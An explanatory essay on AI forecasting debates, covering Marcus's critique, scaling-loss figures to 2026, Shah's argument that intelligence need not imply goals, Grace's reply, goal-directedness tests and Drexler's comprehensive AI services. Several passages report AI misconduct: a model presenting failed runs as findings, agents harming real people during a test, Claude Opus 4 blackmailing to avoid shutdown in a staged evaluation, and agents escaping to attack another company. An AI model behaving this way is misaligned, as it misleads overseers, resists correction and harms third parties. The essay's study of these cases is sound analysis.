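Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, wrote the best-known reply to this optimism, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He argued that general AI would require combining deep learning with other techniques. As an example, he used the made-up word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. A person who hears the definition once can immediately say whether they have one. The networks of 2018 could not learn a concept from a spoken definition, and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

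*Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, lists more of his objections. He thought these systems could not deal with hierarchical structure, struggled with open-ended inference, made little use of prior knowledge, could not tell causes from correlations, and were hard to interpret. His remedies included unsupervised learning, hybrid systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and ideas from psychology.

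Most of Marcus's criticisms were fair descriptions of the systems of 2018, but many were wrong about what scale could not fix. Any current chatbot can use "schmister" correctly after one definition, and models that solve research-level mathematics problems clearly manage open-ended inference. His objection about transparency has held up well, since researchers still struggle to explain why a large network gives a particular answer. He also warned that people often could not trust the answers, which remains a problem even for the best models. For example, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs to Epoch AI as a finding.

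Marcus's remedies did better than his critics usually admit. Learning without labels became the basis of every general language model, although he had hoped for something closer to a child who sets her own problems and reasons about them. Language models also write programs, run them and use the results, which makes the combined system a hybrid of a neural network and explicit rules. But the rules are in ordinary software outside the network. The network learned to use that software through training of a kind the scaling researchers already knew, and nobody had to build a theory of symbols into it.

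### Loss and ability up to 2026

For years, outsiders could not check whether the loss of the leading models kept falling, because the companies kept the figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is another way to express loss, and "log-perplexity" is the loss itself. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model. This means the models typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

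From GPT-4 to the recent model, the loss fell by about 16 percent, the same reduction that the 2020 formula gives for a tenfold increase in parameters. The match is only suggestive, because that formula described ordinary text and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. But Pachocki reported that the model with a loss of 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, and stressed that it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at those levels. The scaling laws let researchers predict the loss, but not what a model with that loss could do.

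The fall was also uneven. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's data on 13 models for METR. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Steady growth in computation can't explain this under a single power law, because the loss would shrink by the same percentage every year and the yearly drop would get smaller. Either computation grew much faster in 2026 or the methods improved. OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in computation, without saying how much each contributed, and a smaller part to AI doing the research.

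Some of the change may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small sample.

By late 2024 many people thought scaling had stalled. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published by Understanding AI, described news reports that large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

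Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he pointed out that this kind of loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported the figures he compared. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

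| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, the larger model, gained 10 points over GPT-4o. Lorica (2026) observed in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gained 22 with almost no change in loss, and that much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who expected all the progress to come from scaling up prediction would have been wrong about these years. Amodei's memo was more accurate, since by his account it included rewards as well as prediction.

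Prediction still contributed a lot to reasoning models. OpenAI explains that GPT-4 already benefited from writing out its reasoning, and that this led its researchers to train reasoning models.

### How much was scale and how much was ideas

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of computation and algorithms from 2012 to 2023. Researchers had estimated that, over those years, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model for the same result by a factor of about 22,000. The computation used had grown by a factor of about ten million. Measured in powers of ten, computation contributed roughly 7 and algorithms a little over 4, so scale accounts for about 60 percent of the total.

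But the gain from algorithms depended on scale too. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much extra computation the models then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and together they had reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Measured in powers of ten, two larger changes accounted for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time. The other was a better balance between parameters and data, after DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate.

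In these experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest loss target, and 29 times at a more demanding one. At the scale of 2023, the researchers estimated the advantage of even an early transformer at about 350 times. This contradicts the Baidu finding that a better design doesn't change the steepness of the curve, at least for this one change. It also makes it impossible to cleanly divide the credit between the transformer and the extra computation, because each would have achieved much less without the other.

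The figure of 350 is uncertain, because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the projection heroic, since it covers five orders of magnitude. It also argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress came from better data.

Patel and Han (2026) tested that idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of the public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 dataset held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 datasets drew on the whole internet and used trained filters to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han warn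 that careful filtering may help large models less, and they say the main value of the design work was to let very large training runs proceed without breakdowns.

Very little of this resembles the new theory of intelligence that skeptics of scaling thought necessary. Filtering web pages and stabilizing large networks took much skilled work, but a researcher from 2018 would have recognized both. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning is harder to classify, because the algorithms were old but applying them to a language model's own chains of thought was a new idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on most of its measures at about the time of the first reasoning models. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning at that time and letting models compute for longer before answering, so the data are not enough to separate the effects of these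 changes.

Whether "existing methods" were enough also depends on when the forecast was made. The transformer came seven months after Christiano's essay, but it was already an existing method for anyone who bet on scale in 2018 or 2019. In measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, no later change to the network's design has come close to it.

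## Rohin Shah's argument that intelligence does not require goals (2018–2019)

In a series of essays in late 2018 and early 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed the view that any sufficiently intelligent machine would have to become a goal-pursuing agent. Many writers who feared such agents held this view, and Shah had once taken it for granted himself. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, which sums up the series, he recalled entering the field believing that the problem was to give an AI the right utility function.

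### From exploitation to goals

The argument Shah answered has three steps. First, others can exploit an agent whose preferences are incoherent, so a very intelligent agent will make them coherent. Second, an agent with coherent preferences maximizes expected utility. Third, an agent that maximizes expected utility pursues a goal, so it will also want the resources and safety that help with almost any goal.

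The first step is Omohundro's point about the traveler who circles between three cities. In a "money pump", somebody else profits from the circle. Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10 cents to exchange any drink for one she likes better. She starts with tea. A trader offers her cocoa for the tea, then coffee for the cocoa, then tea for the coffee, and she pays each time. She ends up with her original tea and 30 cents less, and after a hundred rounds she has lost $30. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give tea a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than cocoa, and cocoa a higher number than tea.

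John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this reasoning to gambles in the 1940s. They proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. With three possible outcomes, three numbers are enough to describe the agent's choices among infinitely many gambles.

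The theorem doesn't limit what the numbers can be. Shah thought it should seem very odd to conclude from a rule about averaging that an AI would take over the world. In a world without chance, the theorem would require little more than that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

### The twitching robot

Shah's main objection was to the third step. He imagined a robot that only twitches. Suppose a long list of random numbers controls its motors, and let h be a complete history of everything that happens to the robot and everything it does. Now define a utility function:

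U(h) = 1 if, at every point in h, the robot does exactly what this robot would in fact do after everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise

Whatever happens, the robot produces a history worth 1, the maximum, so it maximizes expected utility without trying to achieve anything. Anyone can write a function like this for a thermostat, a rock or a superintelligence. If every possible behavior maximizes some utility function, knowing that an AI maximizes one doesn't help us predict what it will do.

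This robot differs from one that wants to twitch as much as possible. If its utility were the number of twitches, a burned-out motor would be a serious loss, and an intelligent version would have reason to collect spare parts and guard its power supply. Under Shah's function, a history in which the motor burns out and the robot never moves again still has utility 1, because this robot lies still once its motor has burned out. It therefore has no reason to prevent the breakdown. Nobody can exploit it either, since it does not trade.

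The construction works because it assigns utility to whole histories, not just to the state of the world at one moment. A traveler who flies to Paris and back ends up at home with less money, much like Ana with her tea, but the airlines have not exploited the traveler, who wanted to see Paris. Coherence would rule out much more behavior if an AI cared only about how things ended up. The theorem does not include that assumption, so anyone who relies on the assumption has to defend it separately.

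Shah used the same idea against the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. If a programmer accidentally assigns a utility of 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, the worst result is a stubbed toe. The disasters in the literature come from a utility function that is wrong about something broad, such as what people value, in a machine that searches the world for ways to score highly.

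Shah expected readers to object that a twitching robot is not intelligent. He answered that a system could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about many outcomes, without using that model to choose its actions. He agreed that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about people, and the original argument was supposed to work from intelligence alone. In 2019, Drexler made the related point that a set of AI services need not act as a single utility maximizer.

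Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Another reviewer thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky meant that expected utility is the right way to model an agent if it already has goals. Shah replied that Yudkowsky's talks and essays had led readers to believe the stronger claim, whatever Yudkowsky had meant.

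A later commenter made a better case for the original argument. If training scores an AI on outcomes, an AI that wastes energy going in circles will score badly, so training will remove any strange preference for doing so. Someone else replied that this is a good reason to expect goals, but that it comes from how people train the AI, because the theorem only shows how a system that cares about outcomes should choose, and training has to make it care. This seems right, and it means that whether an AI has goals depends on what developers decide to build.

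### Would people build goal-directed systems anyway?

Shah thought that AI systems would probably have goals by default. People have goals and want machines to help with them, and if a machine is much more intelligent than its owner, the owner gets the most out of it by handing over most decisions. Gwern had described a similar economic pressure. Pursuing a goal is also one of the few known ways for a machine to find something no person would have thought of, as AlphaGo did with a famous move in 2016. Reinforcement learning, which Shah considered the most likely route to superhuman AI, is designed to produce systems that maximize their total reward.

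Shah did not find these reasons conclusive. The person and the machine together need to be goal-directed, but the machine alone does not. An owner could give it an instruction every morning, and it could plan only for that day. Shah did not claim this was safe, since a very powerful planner might do great harm in a day.

Shah also pointed out that the reinforcement learners of the time mostly repeated what had worked before, and that they trained on short episodes. To train an AI chief executive this way, a company would have to let it run a business from start to finish many times. A thousand five-year attempts would take 5,000 years. He concluded that developers would probably need something other than plain deep reinforcement learning, and that this other method might not produce a goal-directed system.

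Shah found two other reasons less convincing. The first was that humans are intelligent and have goals, but humans are a single example, or a few if animals count, and evolution produced them all. Some people also argued that goals make a system predictable, just as a weak chess player can predict losing to Magnus Carlsen without knowing how. Shah replied that if goal-directed systems tend to cause catastrophes, this only makes the catastrophe easier to predict.

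Shah thought a system could act in the world without being goal-directed, so his argument differed from Karnofsky's case for tools. His example was an assistant that learns by imitating a person. If it imitated Shah and he dropped one project for another, the assistant would switch too, whereas an AI committed to the first project would have reason to stop him from changing his mind. One reader objected that to imitate a person in a new situation, the assistant would have to learn to pursue goals as the person does. Shah partly accepted this, but still expected such an assistant to be less inclined than a human to seek power for itself.

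*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* lists three alternatives to an AI that optimizes for one long-term goal:

- An AI that takes requests in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It would not stop its user from giving it a new task, because it would understand that the user does not want that.
- A "corrigible" AI, meaning one that helps people to correct it and stay in control of it.
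- A collection of AI services with short tasks. One might spend an hour writing a plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and then leave instructions for its successor.

Shah did not know how to build these systems to behave this way reliably. He claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule them out.

Over the following year, Shah came to think it more likely that AGI would have goals. In August 2019 he told interviewers that there was about a 50 percent chance of AGI within two decades, and a 30 to 40 percent chance that it would come from essentially current techniques. If both happened, he thought it about 70 percent likely that the system would be an optimizer, one that searches for ways to achieve something. But he expected it to have a jumble of learned habits pointing roughly in one direction, as a human does, rather than a separate goal attached to a general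 intelligence. He later wrote that deep reinforcement learning seemed more likely to lead to AGI than it had when he wrote the essays, which made goal-directed systems more likely too.

### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, asked Shah whether he was more hopeful about systems without goals. Dai was about equally pessimistic about both, because goal-directed agents have three advantages that the alternatives may struggle to match. Researchers already have a body of theory about them. Goal-directed agents are also economically efficient without extra work, while an alternative has to be both safe and efficient, and competition may push it toward becoming a goal-directed agent anyway. Finally, an agent with the right goal depends less on people, who can be corrupted, manipulated or unable to cooperate.

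Shah was more hopeful. He thought a solution without formal proofs would very likely be adequate, though he strongly agreed that having no theory left researchers confused, and he called this the biggest drawback of his approach. On efficiency, he answered that a machine with a real chance of causing a catastrophe is worth less, and he hoped to convince developers of the danger. On the third point, he observed that an AI's goal also has to come from people. Dai suggested giving an AI the goal of deferring to what idealized humans would want, because real humans might otherwise become corrupted before they could choose to defer. Shah conceded that this could work for a goal-directed AI and that he did not know whether an AI without goals could do the same.

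Dai's point about competition has aged best, since companies did turn their chatbots into agents for commercial reasons.

### Grace's reply

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, agreed that coherence does not logically rule out any behavior. But she argued that it still matters for predicting behavior, because a pressure toward coherence can make some behaviors much more likely without making the others impossible.

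She also distinguished what a system does from what goes on inside it. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other is arguing over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace applied this to a twitching creature she called Alex. An observer can always invent a utility function that Alex's twitches maximize. But suppose Alex has actual preferences that conflict with each other and do not favor twitching. If Alex can notice the conflict and correct it, its behavior will change, even if the twitching looked coherent from outside. Grace guessed that such corrections tend to make behavior more goal-directed.

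The pressure can also come from an AI's makers. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Together, you and the AI have done worse than you could have, so you have a reason to fix the AI.

Grace cautioned that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. A system with nothing like preferences may not be subject to it at all, although competition and its makers' preferences could have a similar effect. Shah replied that the claim she was answering was not the one he had meant. Their positions are compatible, since he denied that intelligence alone produces goals, and she described what may happen to a system that already has something like goals.

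### What tests of current models show

Grace's distinction between behavior and what lies behind it also makes goals hard to measure. A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, with Shah as a co-author, compared a model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

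GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the estimated result with full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and it could reach 17.5 cm with full use of its abilities, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Even a clumsy model can score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

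The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the models could measure them only roughly. A typical error for an 8 cm block was 0.8 cm, so getting an accurate height meant averaging many measurements. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model estimated a block's height as its only task, and used the errors to estimate R*.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. But the models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the test measures a fairly stable trait.

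These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents of late 2026 persist for far longer, so the low scores are weak evidence about current systems. More importantly here, Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard a model pursued the goal in its instructions. If training had also taught it to keep answers short, it might have skipped measurements for that reason, and the test would have counted this as a lack of goal-directedness.

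Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They asked a small OpenAI model to reach a goal square in a maze drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it could handle an instrumental goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key 67 percent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

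Keys usually matter in the games and stories the model learned from, so it may have a habit of fetching them. That is a simpler explanation than a desire for keys, which an observer might infer from these walks alone. Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze, with the positions of the model and the goal, as well as some of the moves it was planning. The model's actions mostly fit what they recovered. This is decent evidence that the model represents the goal it was given and uses it to choose moves, whereas a twitching robot merely fits a utility function.

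Stronger models can take an assignment much too far. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that AI agents had taken harmful and unauthorized actions against real people while trying to complete a test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The institute said the agents' written reasoning was not enough to establish exactly why they had done so.

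Shah's first alternative, an AI that takes requests in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense, is a good description of what companies now sell. It also describes what failed in that test. An agent can do serious harm without a goal of its own if it has a task, enough ability, and too little regard for what the people who set the task would have allowed.

A model with a lasting goal would instead work toward the same outcome across unrelated tasks, without being told to and even when this interfered with its work. The nearest thing to evidence of this comes from staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic let models read a fictional user's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the plan. But Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how the researchers set out to produce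 blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until they got it. The UK institute had criticized many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, and compared them to 1970s studies that claimed apes had learned sign language.

The tests therefore show that current models pursue assigned tasks, sometimes by harmful means, but they can neither show that the models have lasting goals nor rule it out. A model with a hidden goal might behave well as long as doing so served that goal, and Arghal and colleagues recovered only a rough map and some planned moves from a small model in a small maze.

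## Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services (2019)

One of Shah's alternatives to a goal-directed AI was a collection of AI services with short tasks. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, had developed this idea at length. He shared a series of online documents with other researchers between December 2016 and November 2018, and collected them as *Reframing Superintelligence* in January 2019. In his model, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general ability comes from a growing set of task-focused systems, including ones that develop new systems, so nobody has to build a single agent that can do everything.

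In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compared CAIS to Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. Drexler had promoted nanotechnology as a precise form of manufacturing rather than as machines that copy themselves. CAIS similarly treats AI development as a factory that makes better products and better factory equipment.

### How AI could improve AI without rewriting itself

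Drexler summarized his argument in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on January 3, 2019. He began by saying that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of many tasks. Because AI automates tasks, he argued, it will take over more and more of the work that produces better AI.

Drexler argues in his report that if advances in AI eventually make it possible to automate every human task, AI can also automate the parts of AI research that people still do, because those are human tasks. This does not require a program that rewrites itself.

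A laboratory might use one system to design networks and another to clean training data. It could use them to build a better data cleaner in June, then use the cleaner data to train a better network designer in September. Research would speed up, but each finished system would stay the same until the laboratory replaced it. In Omohundro's account, by contrast, the chess robot rewrites its own software. Drexler thought his version was safer because people can test each new system before they use it.

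Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. A brilliant engineer who could no longer form new memories could still solve problems, and a finished AI system can likewise work without learning. In his example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars collects data from all its cars, trains new software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, they gather as much experience in a day as one car would in 274 years.

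Drexler saw general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities. In his model, if a customer wants something that no existing service can do, another service builds one that can. He wrote in his workshop slides, 'The "C" in CAIS does the work of "G" in AGI'. Some of the services could be agents, such as a system that drives a car. He denied only that general ability requires a general agent that modifies itself.

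### Wide knowledge for a bounded task

Drexler's main example was translation. A translation program takes text in one language and returns text in another, and then its task is done. But it may need to know a great deal to do this. The German sentence "Zieh die Mutter an" can mean "Tighten the nut" or "Dress the mother", and a translator has to know something about bolts and families to choose. Drexler thought that knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would all improve translation, so the best translator might have superhuman knowledge of the world.

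Bostrom's instrumental goals would be of little use to such a system, because controlling more computers next year cannot improve the sentence it is translating now. Drexler also expected developers to train for efficiency as well as quality. Suppose the training score is Q − 10t, where Q is the quality of the translation out of 100 and t is the computing time in seconds. A version that translates a sentence in half a second with a quality of 92 scores 87. A version that produces the same translation but takes two seconds longer, because it also plans to take over a data center, scores 67, so training favors the first. In this example, stronger optimization removes computation that doesn't help with the task, whereas in the unified-agent picture it makes an agent more dangerous.

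The training examples, the score and the limits on computing time defined the job well enough to keep Google's translation system on task, so the engineers did not have to write a formal definition of translation. The system learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, and one version with 278 million parameters handled 12 language pairs almost as well as separate systems did.

The translation example shows that a system can know a lot and still do a bounded job. It is much weaker evidence of how many valuable jobs are bounded. Drexler called that an open question for tasks that resemble translation, but elsewhere he wrote that essentially all practical tasks are bounded or can be. He argued that even a search for a cure for cancer would break down into experiments, models of cells, budgets and reviews. But translating a sentence takes half a second, while an agent that spends a week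 on a computer program has time to benefit from more computers, more passwords or fewer interruptions.

### Tiling task-space

A collection of narrow services is general only if each request reaches a service that can handle it. Drexler pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services cover more of the space, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet.

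He also suggested how to match requests to services. Neural networks often represent words, pictures or products as lists of numbers, called embeddings, in which similar things have similar numbers. A system could compute an embedding q for the request, compare it with an embedding k for each service, and pick the service with the highest score:

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

To get q · k, the system multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds the results. The lengths |q| and |k| are each the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in that list. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score near 0 means the two have little in common.

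Suppose the three numbers in each list stand for text, images and chemistry. Someone asks for a translation of a paper about dyes that contains a small diagram, and the request gets the embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.4):

| Service | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| General translator | (1, 0, 0) | 0.91 |
| Chemistry translator | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.97 |
| Photo labeler | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 |

The task goes to the chemistry translator. Real embeddings contain tens to thousands of numbers, but the search can still be fast. Drexler cited an algorithm that the Chinese company Alibaba used to recommend products. It could find 100 close matches among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds.

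If no existing service is close enough to what a customer requests, the request goes to a broader service that trains other services. The first customer has to wait longer and may have to supply data, but later customers can use the new service immediately. Drexler thought such a system would be a general intelligence in every sense that mattered, although no part of it would be general.

### Six predictions

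At least six claims in Drexler's report are definite enough to check:

- AI will automate more and more AI research without agents that modify themselves (sections 1 and 10).
- Developers will build broad abilities by combining focused components (17.5 and 38).
- General agents will offer no compelling value beyond what services provide (12).
- Highly capable services will come before general agents (I.9 and 14.3).
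- AI will learn from text and other records to predict what people approve of (22).
- Competition will give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI (27).

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after the report came out. In 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He thought its abstract model fit the new situation quite well, but admitted that language models were far from anything he had anticipated.

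### Automated AI research

Drexler's prediction about research has held up best. By 2023, he could point to language models that generated training data for other language models, and to Anthropic's use of AI feedback to train its models to follow a constitution.

Companies now measure how much of their research AI can do. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

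| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents may have improved a little less than this. Researchers chose which tasks to give them, and OpenAI warned that those choices may have changed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

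Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project needs one task of each kind, and success at one doesn't affect the others, the chance that the agents complete all three without help is 0.79 × 0.35 × 0.25, or about 7 percent. Even a laboratory with useful agents for every step would therefore need people on most projects. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

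Researchers still value the agents highly. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40 percent of the team's staff. In another survey, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, Infobae reported.

People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the prediction stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his or her own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

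OpenAI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI speeding up the development of future AI. This process doesn't require any system to rewrite itself, so it matches what Drexler described. For example, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that delivers the company's models to customers, which cut the cost of running them by 20 percent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* (2026).

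Drexler was less accurate about the tools laboratories would use. He expected a variety of specialized ones, and argued that agents would be useful products of AI research but not necessary parts of it. At OpenAI, general coding agents now write research code, run experiments, analyze results and help to write them up.

Drexler also expected research tools to stay on task. He wrote that, under pressure to be efficient, they would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked another company, which counts against the broader hope that efficient systems will stay within bounds. After what it called the "Hugging Face incident", OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

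### One general model or many specialized ones

Drexler's prediction about focused components was the least accurate. He wrote that translation, theorem proving, aircraft design, computer hacking and military strategy "will or readily could be" the work of largely separate systems. But OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra as a single model for operating computers, writing code, cybersecurity and scientific analysis.

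By 2023 Drexler had conceded much of this. He had imagined specialized systems that provided specialized services, but one general technology was now translating, summarizing, writing code and answering medical questions. He had also argued that packing so many abilities into one agent would only hide their complexity. He admitted that language models had weakened this argument seriously, but not decisively.

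Drexler's critics had expected something like this in 2019. Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not split neatly. For example, to write his comments on CAIS, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through reading and conversation. That impression drew on much of his other knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how a service for understanding ideas would pass it to a service for writing essays. Engineers could let the services learn their own ways of communicating, but then people might no longer know what each service did, and Drexler's case for safety relied on people knowing this.

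Ngo also thought a shared system would be more efficient, because people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. For example, if training a model to have a good command of English costs $10 million, training one separately for each of a thousand services costs $10 billion. If the services share one model, and adapting it to each job costs $100,000, the total is $110 million.

Services in Drexler's model can share components. Many services could use the same language component, just as many phone apps use the same map. Companies did something similar when they trained one base model and adapted it to different uses, but the base model turned out to be able to do most of the services' jobs itself.

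Shah made the most general version of the objection in an email exchange with Drexler. He predicted that, with enough computation, data and parameters, a single opaque system would outperform a transparent collection of modules at any given task. Computer vision, language processing and robotics had all improved greatly when researchers switched to end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system at once to improve its final output. He agreed that modular systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations, and expected them to come first, with integrated systems gradually replacing them.

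Drexler replied that end-to-end training had worked on narrow tasks, while a general system would have to connect many kinds of input to many kinds of output. In his report, he had asked what input, output and objective could possibly train one system to hold a conversation, drive a car and do AI research. At the time, researchers found it difficult to transfer learning even between similar video games. He also thought fields such as organic chemistry, planetary motion and ancient Greek had few direct links, whether people or machines worked on them.

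In 2020, GPT-3 largely showed why it could be useful to train one model on unrelated subjects. It took in text, produced text, and was trained to predict the next word. A model trained on text about both ancient Greek and planets can use the same skills to follow an argument or interpret a question in either subject, even though knowing Greek may help little with studying planets. Google's translation system, in which one network learned 12 language pairs, had already suggested this. Drexler had described that result in detail, but used it to show that broad knowledge can support a bounded task.

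In *How lumpy AI services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) compared the fear that a few powerful AI agents will take over the world to Marx and Engels's expectation that capitalism would end with a few giant firms controlling everything. Hanson had long argued that a sudden takeover by one small system was unlikely because innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. He observed that Drexler was making a somewhat similar argument about tasks.

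The distinction matters because a large supplier can do small tasks. One company can use the same expensive model to translate a letter and check an invoice. Drexler used the example of self-driving cars to explain why individual machines would not learn alone, since the cost of central training per car falls as the fleet grows. The same saving is a reason to train one model for many kinds of work.

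Companies still specialize general models for particular jobs through extra training and instructions, and connect them to search engines and other software. In 2023, Drexler concluded that general abilities can support focused roles, and that many applications still combined several tools and models.

This supports part of Drexler's description, but less of his case for safety. He expected systems to reliably lack skills far from their task, so that a translation program, for instance, could not guide a vehicle. When a customer asks GPT-6 Astra to translate a letter, the model can still write software and probe computer networks.

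### The value and timing of general agents

Drexler wrote that "AGI agents offer no compelling value", by which he meant agents that improve themselves, act autonomously and pursue open-ended goals. He argued that services could do anything useful such an agent could do, and that people could test each service, compare it with competitors and have other services criticize its work. A table in his workshop slides describes autonomous AGI as "uniquely valuable" in the usual models and "needlessly risky" in his own.

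Drexler thought people would probably build AGI "unless actively prevented", because so many dreamed of it. He also thought some combinations of services could be unsafe. For example, a reinforcement learning system with internet access, rewarded for moving money into certain accounts, might bet that a company's shares would fall and then crash a power grid.

By 2023 Drexler thought that language models had brought general agents closer than he had expected. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful single agents were better than teams of task-focused ones, but he expected people to develop single agents anyway, partly out of habit and for prestige. Ngo had similarly written in 2019 that researchers would be biased toward a single agent because people think in terms of individuals with goals.

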